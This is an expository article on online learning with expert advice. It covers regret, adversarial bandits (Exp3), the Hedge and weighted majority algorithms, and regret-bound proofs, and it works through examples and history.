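# Exponentially weighted forecasting with expert advice and regret in adversarial bandits

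## The repeated prediction game and how regret is counted

Prediction with expert advice is a mathematical model of sequential decision-making. In each of many rounds, a learner can consult several experts before acting. An expert is any source of advice, such as a weather service or a computer program, and its advice need not be good. The learner assumes nothing about the process that produces its losses. Its performance is measured by regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the expert that did best in hindsight.

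The best-known method for this problem gives each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially with the expert's accumulated loss, and relies on the experts in proportion to their weights. It is called the exponentially weighted forecaster, Hedge or multiplicative weights. Exp3 and Exp4 extend it to the harder case in which the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. This case is called the adversarial bandit problem because a gambler choosing among slot machines also sees only the result of the machine they played, and "one-armed bandit" is American slang for a slot machine.

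*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) contrasts the model with the classical statistical theory of prediction, in which outcomes come from a stationary random process and the forecaster estimates its properties from past outcomes. Without such a process, a prediction rule has no expected loss and there is no obvious baseline to compare it with, so the experts serve as the baseline.

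### One round of the game

There are K actions, N experts and T rounds; T is the horizon. Round t runs as follows.

1. Each expert recommends an action, or a probability distribution over the actions, and the learner sees all the recommendations.
2. The learner settles on its own probability distribution $p_t$ over the actions and draws its action $I_t$ from it.
3. The adversary, without seeing the draw, fixes a loss $\ell_t(i)$ between 0 and 1 for every action $i$.
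4. The learner suffers the loss $\ell_t(I_t)$ and receives feedback.

The adversary is whatever sets the losses, which could be the weather. Steps 2 and 3 can happen in either order, as long as the adversary sets this round's losses without seeing the learner's draw and the learner draws without seeing those losses. The adversary may know everything else, including the learner's program. *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025) uses a game of this form, in which the adversary moves at the same time as the learner and knows the learner's strategy.

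Feedback comes in two kinds. Under full information, the learner sees the losses of all K actions and can work out what each expert would have lost. Weather forecasting is an example, since anyone can score every forecast at the end of the day. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only $\ell_t(I_t)$. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, motivate this case with a sender who chooses one of several network routes for each packet of data. The sender learns the transmission cost of the chosen route only, and the costs are unlikely to follow any stationary distribution. The paper's results are for rewards between 0 and 1. Setting loss equal to 1 minus reward leaves the regret unchanged, because each total reward becomes T minus a total loss and the T's cancel in the difference.

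An oblivious adversary chooses the whole table of losses, T rows by K columns, before the first round. An adaptive adversary may let $\ell_t$ depend on the learner's earlier draws $I_1,\dots,I_{t-1}$. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi think the oblivious model is realistic for weather, which does not react to forecasts, but unrealistic for the stock market or for a game against people who are watching the learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) point out in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that the distinction matters only when the learner randomises, because an adversary can simulate a deterministic learner from start to finish and write the worst table in advance.

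Under full information, adaptivity often helps the adversary less than one would expect. Suppose $p_t$ depends only on past losses and not on which actions the learner drew, as in the exponentially weighted forecaster. The loss table then determines the learner's average loss in round t, $\sum_i p_t(i)\ell_t(i)$, and the sum of these averages over all rounds. A bound on that sum that holds for every table written in advance therefore also holds for any table an adaptive adversary produces, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove as a lemma. The argument fails under bandit feedback, because there $p_t$ depends on which losses the learner saw, and hence on its own draws.

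### Regret, and two ways to average it

The learner's regret against the best fixed action is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(I_t)-\min_{i=1,\dots,K}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i).$$

The subtracted term is the comparator's loss, and the comparator can instead be the best expert in a pool of $N$. If expert $n$ gives action $i$ the probability $\xi^n_t(i)$, that expert's loss in round $t$ is $\sum_i \xi^n_t(i)\ell_t(i)$, and the minimum is over experts instead of actions. The comparator can also be the best sequence of actions $(j_1,\dots,j_T)$, in which the action may change from round to round. The expert pool is the general case, because a fixed action is an expert who always gives the same advice, and a sequence of actions is an expert whose advice for every round is fixed in advance.

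Regret depends on the comparator. Suppose action 1 loses 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and action 2 does the reverse. Over 100 rounds, each fixed action loses 50, while an expert who recommends action 1 in odd rounds and action 2 in even rounds loses nothing. A learner with a total loss of 50 therefore has regret 0 against the best fixed action and regret 50 against this expert. Regret can also be negative, since a learner that detects the alternation immediately could have regret near −50 against the best fixed action. Auer and colleagues call regret against the best single action "weak regret".

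Dividing the regret $R_T$ by T gives the learner's average loss per round minus the comparator's. If $R_T$ grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss approaches the comparator's or falls below it. A regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. A regret of T/10 is always 0.1 per round. The guarantee is relative to the comparator, so if every expert loses 0.6 per round, a learner with excellent regret may also lose 0.6 per round.

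Because the learner draws its actions at random, $R_T$ is a random quantity, and there are two natural ways to average it. The expected regret is the mean of $R_T$ itself,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\sum_{t=1}^T\big(\ell_t(I_t)-\ell_t(i)\big)\Big],$$

and the pseudo-regret takes the maximum outside the expectation,

$$\overline{R}_T=\max_i\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\big(\ell_t(I_t)-\ell_t(i)\big)\Big].$$

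Expected regret uses the best action of each run as its comparator, whereas pseudo-regret uses a single action chosen before any randomness plays out and kept for all runs. Choosing separately for each run does at least as well as choosing once, so $\overline{R}_T\le\mathbb{E}[R_T]$. The two are equal when an oblivious adversary fixes a deterministic table, since the best action in that table does not depend on chance.

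Pseudo-regret and expected regret can differ when the losses are random. Suppose there are two actions and two rounds, and in each round a fair coin decides which action loses 1 while the other loses 0. Any learner loses 1 on average over the two rounds, and so does each action, so the pseudo-regret is 0. But half the time both tosses give the same result and one action loses nothing; otherwise each action loses 1. The better action in hindsight therefore loses 1/2 on average, and the expected regret is 1/2. Over T rounds, the pseudo-regret stays at 0 while the expected regret grows like $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$, which is about 4 at T = 100.

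Against an adaptive adversary the gap can be as large as the game allows. Let neither action lose anything in round 1. From round 2 on, let the action that the learner drew in round 1 lose 0 every time and the other lose 1. A learner that tosses a fair coin in every round loses (T − 1)/2 on average. Action 1 loses nothing if the learner drew it first and T − 1 if not, which also averages (T − 1)/2, and the same goes for action 2. The pseudo-regret is again 0. Yet in every single run one action finishes with no loss at all, and the expected regret is (T − 1)/2. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi start from the pseudo-regret because it is the easier of the two to bound against an adaptive adversary; the price is that a small value is compatible with consistently bad runs. (They also note that regret itself becomes ambiguous here, since a learner that had stuck to one action would have faced different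 losses.)

### Why the learner must randomise

An adversary can force any deterministic learner choosing between two actions to have regret of at least T/2 over T rounds. The past determines the learner's next choice, so the adversary can compute it in advance and assign loss 1 to that action and 0 to the other. The learner's total loss is then T. The two actions' total losses also add up to T, so the better action loses at most T/2, which gives the regret bound. With K actions, the adversary assigns loss 1 to the chosen action and 0 to the rest. The best action then loses at most T/K, so the regret is at least T(1 − 1/K), a bound that increases with K.

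Sometimes a bad sequence can be found without simulating the algorithm. The obvious rule is to follow the leader, which means choosing the action with the smallest total loss so far. This rule fails on alternating losses of the kind Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use against it. Let action 1 lose 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and action 2 lose 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After the first round, the leader is always the action about to lose 1, so the rule loses 1 in every later round, while each action loses only about T/2 in total.

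If the learner tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, the adversary cannot predict the choice. The adversary may know that $p_t$ puts probability 1/2 on each action, but assigning a loss of 1 to either one gives the learner an expected loss of only 1/2. There is one other way to limit the loss, which works when predictions are numbers that the learner can average and the loss is a convex function of the prediction. For example, suppose a forecaster must state a probability of rain, and the loss is the distance between that number and the outcome (0 or 1). When the experts are split, the forecaster can say 1/2 and lose exactly 1/2 whatever the outcome. The two methods are mathematically close because the randomising learner's average loss is linear in $p_t$, and linear functions are convex.

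Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) met the same obstacle in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* when counting mistakes on yes-or-no predictions. In the long run, their deterministic weighted vote is guaranteed to make at most about twice as many mistakes as the best predictor in the pool. Their randomised version brings the expected mistake rate arbitrarily close to the best predictor's. The argument above explains the factor of two. If one expert always says yes and another always says no, an adversary can force T mistakes on any deterministic learner, while the better expert makes at most T/2.

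### Why the comparator must be restricted

No learner can guarantee low regret against the best sequence of actions, the strongest comparator. Suppose that in each round a separate fair coin for each of K actions decides whether its loss is 1 or 0. The tosses are independent of the learner's choices, so every learner loses T/2 on average over T rounds. The best sequence loses only in rounds where all K actions have loss 1, which is a fraction $2^{-K}$ of rounds on average. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the learner loses about 5,000 and the best sequence about 10. For any learner, at least one fixed loss table must give regret at least as large as the average over the random tables, and an oblivious adversary could choose that table in advance.

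The best fixed action is a much weaker comparator. On the same ten actions and 10,000 rounds, it loses about 4,920, so the learner's regret is about 80 instead of about 4,990.

Sequences that seldom switch actions lie between these. Auer and colleagues let the regret bound depend on what they call the hardness of the sequence, roughly the number of times it changes action, and the bound becomes trivial as the hardness nears T. Limiting the switches helps because it leaves far fewer sequences. With two actions and 100 rounds, only 200 of the $2^{100}$ sequences (about $10^{30}$) switch at most once. Regret bounds for a pool grow with the logarithm of its size, and the logarithm of $2^{T}$ is proportional to T, so the bound for all sequences allows linear regret. For sequences made of at most $k$ constant stretches, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the regret per round can vanish if $k\ln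 T$ grows more slowly than T.

### Origins

The game has roots in the 1950s. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, extended von Neumann's theorem on two-player games to vector payoffs, and one can derive from this a randomised player whose regret per round vanishes. A year later James Hannan published a more direct strategy for repeated play with the same property. It follows the leader after adding a small random perturbation to the totals, so the alternating sequence above no longer makes it fail. For a player with K moves against an opponent with m, his regret bound over T rounds was $K\sqrt{3mT/2}$. With ten moves each and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3,900, while the exponentially weighted forecaster now guarantees about 107.

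Hannan had been an army weather forecaster in the Second World War, and at one stage he made forecasts by searching the records for days like the current one. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, report that for decades few people other than his students knew the details of his results, perhaps because his style and notation were cryptic. Computer scientists rediscovered the work in the 1990s. A learner is now called Hannan consistent if its regret per round tends to zero or below with probability one.

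In 1965 Thomas Cover found an almost exact solution for the case where the learner predicts a sequence of bits using two experts, one who always predicts 0 and one who always predicts 1. The minimax regret, meaning the smallest regret any learner can guarantee against the worst adversary, is $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$ to leading order. This is the expected regret that the fair coin produced in the two-action example, so for these two experts no adversary can force appreciably more regret than by tossing a coin.

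The general form of the game, with an arbitrary pool of experts, came from learning theory. Littlestone and Warmuth asked how a learner should combine prediction algorithms without knowing which will do well, in a report later published as a journal article (1994). Vladimir Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) generalised their weighted vote to a broader class of losses, and its construction includes the Bayesian rule as a special case.

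Herbert Robbins's original bandit problem was statistical, with each slot machine paying out from its own fixed distribution. In Hannan's repeated game, the player knew the payoff table and saw the opponent's moves. In 1968 Alfredo Baños studied a player who had neither kind of information and saw only its own payoff, which, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi observe, is exactly the adversarial bandit with an adaptive adversary. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire came to the problem independently and presented it at a computer science conference in Milwaukee as *Gambling in a rigged casino* (1995); the full journal version followed in 2002. In their model, the casino owner may set every machine's payoff in every round, even maliciously. Setting all the payoffs to zero would cause the gambler no regret, because no machine would then be better than any other.

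## The exponentially weighted forecaster when every loss is seen

In the easiest version of the game, the learner answers a yes-or-no question in every round and knows that one expert is never wrong, but not which one. Suppose there are 1,000 experts. The learner keeps a list of those who have made no mistakes so far and follows the majority of them. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner removes at least half of the listed experts. After $m$ mistakes, at most $1000/2^m$ experts remain. The perfect expert is always one of them, so $2^m\le 1000$, and the learner makes at most 9 mistakes however many rounds there are. For $N$ experts, the limit is $\log_2 N$, rounded down.

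Littlestone and Warmuth call this the Halving Algorithm and note that Barzdin and Freivalds had studied schemes of the same type in the 1970s. Although the rule is deterministic, the adversary cannot force a mistake in every round, because the assumption that a perfect expert exists restricts the losses the adversary may set. Without that assumption, the learner has no expert left to follow once every expert has erred.

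### Weighted majority and its factor of two

Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy was to reduce an expert's weight after a mistake instead of removing the expert. Every expert starts with weight 1. The learner adds up the weights behind "yes" and behind "no", gives the answer with the larger total, and then multiplies the weight of each expert who was wrong by a constant β between 0 and 1. Setting β to 0 gives the halving rule.

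To count the mistakes, follow the total weight W. When the learner errs, the experts who were wrong held at least half of W. Their part shrinks by the factor β, so W falls to at most $(1+\beta)/2$ of its former value, and after $m$ mistakes it is at most $N((1+\beta)/2)^m$. The best expert, with $m^*$ mistakes, still has weight at least $\beta^{m^*}$, and W cannot be smaller than one of its own parts. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

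$$m\ \le\ \frac{\ln N+m^*\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

If the best of 1,000 experts errs 100 times, setting β = 1/2 guarantees at most 264 mistakes. If the best expert errs 10,000 times, setting β = 0.95 guarantees at most 20,532. The coefficient of $m^*$ falls towards 2 as β approaches 1 but never drops below 2.

The factor of 2 comes from the vote. Let β = 1 − ε with ε small. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the weight was on the wrong answer, so W falls by at least a fraction ε/2. When the best expert makes a mistake, its weight falls by a fraction ε. The learner can therefore make about two mistakes for each mistake the best expert makes before W drops to the best expert's weight.

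The learner can remove the factor of 2 by drawing one expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and repeating that expert's answer. If experts with a share $r$ of the weight are wrong, the learner errs with probability $r$, and W falls by exactly the fraction ε$r$. One expected mistake by the learner therefore lowers W by about the same factor as one mistake by the best expert lowers that expert's weight.

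### The forecaster

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended this scheme from right and wrong answers to any losses between 0 and 1 and called the result Hedge. They illustrate it with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. Before each race he divides a fixed stake among them according to how well they have done.

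Let $\ell_t(n)$ be expert $n$'s loss in round $t$, which under full information the learner can work out for every expert, and let $L_t(n)$ be that expert's total loss after $t$ rounds. With a learning rate η > 0, expert $n$ has the weight

$$w_t(n)=e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(n)}$$

at the start of round $t$. The sum of the weights is $W_t$, and expert $n$'s share is $q_t(n)=w_t(n)/W_t$. All weights start at 1. After each round the learner multiplies expert $n$'s weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_t(n)}$, so a full loss costs an expert the factor $e^{-\eta}$, which plays the part of β, and a loss of 1/2 costs it the square root of that.

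The shares depend only on the experts' past losses. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe this as the advantage of exponential weights, because a forecaster with polynomial weights must also track its own past predictions.

The exponential form has another derivation, which ties it to following the leader. Among all ways of dividing the weight, the shares $q_t$ are the ones that minimise

$$\sum_n q(n)L_{t-1}(n)+\frac1\eta\sum_n q(n)\ln\big(N q(n)\big).$$

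The first sum is the past loss of the mixture $q$. The second is zero when all shares are equal and grows to $\ln N$ when one expert has everything, so it penalises concentration. As η grows, the penalty vanishes and the learner follows the leader, which does badly on the alternating losses in the earlier example. As η shrinks towards 0, the shares stay equal and the learner ignores the evidence. Rules of this form are called follow-the-regularised-leader, and *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) organises the subject around them and a close relative, online mirror descent.

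Here is a run with three experts, A, B and C, over five rounds, with η = 0.5. Each weight starts at 1, so W starts at 3.

| Round | Losses of A, B, C | Shares of A, B, C | Learner's expected loss | W after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | 2.213 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.452, 0.274, 0.274 | 0.274 | 1.974 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.506 | 1.581 |
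| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.384, 0.384, 0.233 | 0.384 | 1.342 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.452, 0.274, 0.274 | 0.548 | 1.053 |
| Total | 1, 3, 3 | | 2.379 | |

In round 2, for example, A has weight 1 and the other two have $e^{-0.5}\approx 0.607$ each. Only C loses, so the learner's expected loss is C's share of the total weight, 0.607/2.213 = 0.274. Expert A does best over the five rounds, with a total loss of 1, and the learner's regret is about 1.38.

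### Averaging the advice or drawing one expert

A learner can use the shares in two ways, depending on whether it can average the experts' advice.

When the experts predict numbers, such as a chance of rain, and the loss is a convex function of the prediction, the learner predicts the weighted average of the experts' numbers. By Jensen's inequality, its loss is at most the weighted average of the experts' losses, $\sum_n q_t(n)\ell_t(n)$. It can be much less. For example, if two experts with equal shares predict 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared error, the learner predicts 1/2 and loses 1/4 whether the outcome is 0 or 1, while the experts lose 1/2 on average. The learner needs no randomness, so the bound holds for its actual loss.

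When advice cannot be averaged, as with yes-or-no answers or a choice between network routes, the learner draws one expert with probabilities $q_t$ and follows its recommendation. If the expert recommends a distribution over actions, the learner draws an action from it. The learner's expected loss is then exactly $\sum_n q_t(n)\ell_t(n)$, so Jensen's inequality is unnecessary and the loss function can have any shape as long as its values lie between 0 and 1. But the guarantee now applies to the expected loss, and the loss in a single run can be higher or lower.

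Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, connect the two uses through the distance loss from the earlier rain example, $|p-y|$ for a forecast $p$ of an event $y$. A forecaster who tosses a coin that lands "rain" with probability $p$ and announces the result is wrong with probability exactly $|p-y|$. On a rainy day, a forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.3, and the coin-tossing forecaster has the same loss on average.

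### The proof of the regret bound

The learner's expected loss in round $t$ is $\hat\ell_t=\sum_n q_t(n)\ell_t(n)$, its sum over all $T$ rounds is $\hat L_T$, and the total loss of the best expert is $L^*$. The proof bounds the logarithm of $W_{T+1}$, the sum of the weights after the last round, below by a quantity that contains $L^*$ and above by one that contains $\hat L_T$.

From below, the best expert is enough. Its final weight is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, the other weights are positive, and $W_1=N$, so

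$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1}\ \ge\ -\eta L^*-\ln N.$$

This argument assumes a fixed learning rate η. If η changed between rounds, the best expert's final weight would depend on more than its total loss.

From above, start with a single round. The update multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_t(n)}$, and dividing by $W_t$ turns the weights into shares:

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_n q_t(n)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(n)}.$$

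This exact equation holds because the learner sees every loss. A learner that saw only the loss of the expert it followed could not carry out the update.

The right-hand side is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, where X is the loss of an expert drawn with probabilities $q_t$. Hoeffding's lemma bounds such averages. For a random quantity X between $a$ and $b$ and any number $s$,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{sX}\ \le\ s\,\mathbb{E}X+\frac{s^2(b-a)^2}{8}.$$

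To see why, treat the left-hand side as a function of $s$. At $s=0$ its value is 0 and its slope is the mean of X. Its second derivative at any $s$ is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution on the same interval, and a quantity confined to an interval of length $b-a$ has variance at most $(b-a)^2/4$, the value it takes when half the probability sits at each end. Taylor's theorem multiplies this by $s^2/2$, which gives the last term. With $s=-\eta$ and losses between 0 and 1,

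$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\ \le\ -\eta\,\hat\ell_t+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

The analysis assumes that the losses are bounded. The error term depends on their spread within a round, so a round in which all experts lose the same amount adds nothing to it.

Adding up these inequalities over the T rounds makes every intermediate $W_t$ cancel:

$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1}\ \le\ -\eta\hat L_T+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

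The cancellation again needs a fixed η, since otherwise the weights at the end of one round would not be the weights at the start of the next. The upper bound must be at least as large as the lower one, so $-\eta L^*-\ln N\le-\eta\hat L_T+\eta^2T/8$. Dividing by η and rearranging gives the regret bound

$$\hat L_T-L^*\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A larger η shrinks the first term and swells the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, and there

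$$\hat L_T-L^*\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

This last step requires the learner to know T before the first round, but lowering η over time gives a bound of the same order without that knowledge. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107, the number compared with Hannan's earlier.

If the learner averages the experts' predictions and the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality completes the proof by showing that the learner's actual loss in each round is at most $\hat\ell_t$. Bubeck's *Tutorial on Bandits Games* gives the argument for the randomised learner on one slide.

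The proof assumes nothing about how the losses are generated, so the result holds against any adversary the game allows, including adaptive ones. The losses must be bounded, however. If they run from 0 to M, the learner can divide them all by M, and the regret bound becomes M times as large. If they have no upper limit, the adversary can wait until the last round and put an arbitrarily large loss on the expert with the largest share, so no regret bound in terms of N and T alone can hold.

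In the five-round example, the bound for η = 0.5 is $2\ln 3+0.3125\approx 2.51$, while the actual regret is 1.38. Of the 1.13 gap, 1.10 comes from the lower half of the proof, which bounds the total final weight from below by A's weight of 0.607 and drops the 0.446 that B and C still hold. Hoeffding's lemma accounts for the other 0.03. The bound for five rounds and three experts is smallest at η ≈ 1.33, where it is 1.66. On these losses, that change in η barely affects the learner's expected loss, which is about 2.38 at both rates.

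Looser versions of the upper half give weaker constants. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi first use a general argument that also covers other weightings. It gives ηT/2 in place of ηT/8, and tuning then yields $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, twice the sharper bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. Freund and Schapire replace the exponential curve with the straight line joining its end points. With only T known, they obtain $\sqrt{2T\ln N}+\ln N$, which is about 217 when the sharper bound is 107. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on the constant in the sharper bound when N and T are both large.

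The potential $W$ also shows that, with a fixed learning rate, a learner who draws experts at random never has a smaller expected total loss than the best expert, whatever the losses. Every expert's final weight is at most $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so $W_{T+1}\le Ne^{-\eta L^*}$. Since $W_1=N$, this gives $\ln(W_{T+1}/W_1)\le-\eta L^*$. Jensen's inequality applied to the exponential function gives $\ln(W_{t+1}/W_t)\ge-\eta\hat\ell_t$ in each round. Summing over rounds and combining the two bounds gives $\hat L_T\ge L^*$. A learner who averages the experts' predictions can have a smaller loss than the best expert, as in the squared-error example if the outcomes alternate and $\eta$ is small.

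### Why the number of experts enters through its logarithm

With equal starting weights, the best of N experts begins with 1/N of the total weight. If its total loss is at least D lower than every other expert's, each of the others has at most $e^{-\eta D}$ times the best expert's weight, so together they have at most $(N-1)e^{-\eta D}$ times that weight. A lead of $\ln N/\eta$ therefore gives the best expert more than half of the total. Doubling N raises the required lead by only $\ln 2/\eta$. Over 10,000 rounds, the tuned regret bound is about 107 for ten experts, 186 for a thousand and 263 for a million.

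A large pool therefore adds little to the regret, and since an extra expert can lower $L^*$ but never raise it, adding one is often worthwhile even on slight grounds. The main limit is computing time. Littlestone and Warmuth point out that the learner has to run every expert in every round, so the pool becomes too large to handle long before its size has much effect on the number of mistakes.

Strictly speaking, the relevant quantity is the starting share of the experts who do well, and N is a stand-in for it. If $N_L$ experts finish with a total loss of at most L, the lower half of the proof can keep all of their weights instead of one, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the resulting bound as an exercise:

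$$\hat L_T\ \le\ L+\frac1\eta\ln\frac{N}{N_L}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Entering every expert a hundred times multiplies N by 100 but does not change the bound. Nikolaou and Terzi (2026), in *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback*, benefit from the same effect. Their learner picks up to $k$ of $n$ items in each round and collects a reward for the set. They run exponential weights over the individual items and compare against a set of $k$ items with equal shares, which together start with $k/n$ of the weight. When the learner sees the whole reward function, their regret bound contains $\ln(n/k)$ instead of the expected $\ln n$.

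### Unequal starting weights

A learner who has reason to trust some experts more than others can give them more weight at the start. Let expert $n$ begin with weight $\pi(n)$, where the starting weights add up to 1. Then $W_1=1$, expert $n$'s final weight is $\pi(n)e^{-\eta L_T(n)}$, and the upper half of the proof does not change at all. For every expert $n$ at once,

$$\hat L_T\ \le\ L_T(n)+\frac1\eta\ln\frac1{\pi(n)}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

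Equal weights of 1/N give back $\ln N$.

Suppose a learner with 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds sets η to about 0.074, the best value for equal starting weights, which guarantees a regret of at most 186. If it instead gives half of the starting weight to one favourite and divides the rest evenly, the bound against the favourite falls to about 102. Against each of the other 999 experts it rises only to about 195, because halving an expert's starting weight adds $\ln 2/\eta$, about 9, to the bound. Favouring the wrong expert therefore does little harm, unless the learner gives some expert a weight of exactly 0, which stays at 0 however well that expert does. With unequal weights, no single η is best against every expert.

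Freund and Schapire call the starting weights a prior, and for yes-or-no predictions the Bayesian reading is exact. If one expert is picked at random according to π, and in each round the correct answer agrees with that expert's answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, independently of other rounds, then the shares $q_t$ are the posterior probabilities that each expert is the one picked. With η = 0.5 the chosen expert would be right about 62% of the time, and after the five rounds in the table the probability that it is A would be 0.576. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi remark on how robust this makes the Bayesian rule, since the regret bound holds on every individual sequence, including those that are very unlikely under the model.

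Unequal starting weights also allow an infinite pool of experts. If the $i$-th expert starts with weight $1/(i(i+1))$, the weights add up to 1 and the regret bound against that expert contains $\ln(i(i+1))$, which is roughly twice $\ln i$. Because no algorithm can store infinitely many weights, Littlestone and Warmuth devised a version of weighted majority that adds experts gradually as the learner makes mistakes. Compared with an idealized algorithm that tracks every weight, this version adds only 1 to the numerator of the mistake bound, in base-2 logarithms. With starting weights of $1/(i(i+1))$, however, the number of experts in use can grow exponentially with the number of mistakes. Starting weights of $2^{-i}$ keep that growth about linear, but the term for expert $i$ is then proportional to $i$, which weakens the bound when the good experts are far down the list.

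## The learning rate, and cases where regret grows more slowly

The basic regret bound, $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, holds only for a learner who tunes η to the right horizon. With ten experts, for example, a learner who tunes η for 10,000 rounds and then plays a million has a bound of about 5,400, five times the bound with the right η. The basic bound also covers every sequence of losses between 0 and 1, and many sequences are easier than the worst one.

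Splitting the regret into two parts shows where a learner can gain. Define the mix loss of round $t$ as

$$m_t=-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_n q_t(n)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(n)}.$$

It equals $-\frac1\eta\ln(W_{t+1}/W_t)$, the quantity that telescoped in the proof of the basic bound. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, call the difference $\delta_t=\hat\ell_t-m_t$ the mixability gap. If $M_T$ and $\Delta_T$ are the totals of $m_t$ and $\delta_t$, then

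$$\hat L_T-L^*=(M_T-L^*)+\Delta_T.$$

The two halves of the basic proof bound these parts separately. With a fixed η, the first part is at most $\ln N/\eta$ however long the game lasts, and the gap is between 0 and η/8 in each round, so the regret can grow past $\ln N/\eta$ only through the gap. In the five-round example with η = 0.5, the regret of 1.379 is 1.094 from the first part plus 0.285 from the gap.

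### When the learner does not know the horizon

When the horizon is unknown, the learner can use the doubling trick. The learner plays in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and at the start of each block resets the weights and tunes η for that block's length. Each block's regret bound is √2 times the previous one, so the bounds add up to at most $\sqrt2/(\sqrt2-1)\approx 3.41$ times the bound for a known horizon. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 366 instead of 107.

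Restarting discards what the learner has learned about the experts. The learner can instead lower the rate a little in every round and recompute each weight from the expert's total loss so far, as $w_t(n)=e^{-\eta_tL_{t-1}(n)}$. For $\eta_t=\sqrt{8\ln N/t}$, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a regret bound of twice the known-horizon bound plus $\sqrt{\ln N/8}$, or 215 in the example. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) uses a sharper analysis with $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. This is √2 times the known-horizon bound, or 152 in the example.

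The proof must cope with weights that no longer carry over from round to round. Let $M_t^{(\eta)}=-\frac1\eta\ln\big(\frac1N\sum_n e^{-\eta L_t(n)}\big)$ be the total mix loss after $t$ rounds at a fixed rate η. This total never increases as η grows. Under a changing rate, round $t$ contributes $M_t^{(\eta_t)}-M_{t-1}^{(\eta_t)}$. Since $\eta_t\le\eta_{t-1}$, the subtracted term is at least $M_{t-1}^{(\eta_{t-1})}$, and putting that in its place makes the sum telescope to $M_T^{(\eta_T)}$, which is at most $L^*+\ln N/\eta_T$. Adding the gaps gives

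$$\hat L_T-L^*\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta_T}+\frac18\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t.$$

With $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$, each of the two terms is at most $\frac12\sqrt{T\ln N}$, because $\sum_t 1/\sqrt t\le 2\sqrt T$.

### Curved losses

For some losses the gap adds nothing to the regret, provided that the learner can average the experts' predictions. Let $\ell(p,y)$ be the loss of predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$. The loss is exp-concave at rate $\eta$ if $e^{-\eta\ell(p,y)}$ is a concave function of $p$ for every $y$. By Jensen's inequality, the weighted average of the predictions then has a loss of at most $m_t$, so the learner's total loss is at most $M_T$ and its regret is at most $\ln N/\eta$ for every $T$. The learner doesn't need to know $T$ in advance, and the losses need no upper limit.

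The same argument works with the shares alone. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, a 2017 paper, bounds the learner's excess loss over expert $n$ in round $t$ by $\frac1\eta\ln\frac{q_{t+1}(n)}{q_t(n)}$. When these bounds are summed over rounds, the intermediate shares cancel, so the regret against expert $n$ is at most $\frac1\eta\ln\big(N q_{T+1}(n)\big)$. The regret against an expert can therefore reach $\ln N/\eta$ only if that expert ends with all the weight.

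The log loss is the standard example. A forecaster who gave probability $p$ to the outcome that occurred loses $-\ln p$. Here $e^{-\ell}$ is that probability, which is linear in the forecast, so η = 1 works and the learner's loss equals the mix loss. The update multiplies each expert's weight by the probability it gave to the outcome, which is Bayes' rule, and the learner's forecast is the Bayesian mixture. Suppose one expert forecasts rain with probability 0.9 every day, another forecasts 0.5, and it rains for three days. The experts gave this sequence probabilities 0.729 and 0.125, and the mixture gave it their average, 0.427. The learner loses 0.851 and the better expert loses 0.316, so the regret is 0.535, below the bound of $\ln 2\approx0.693$.

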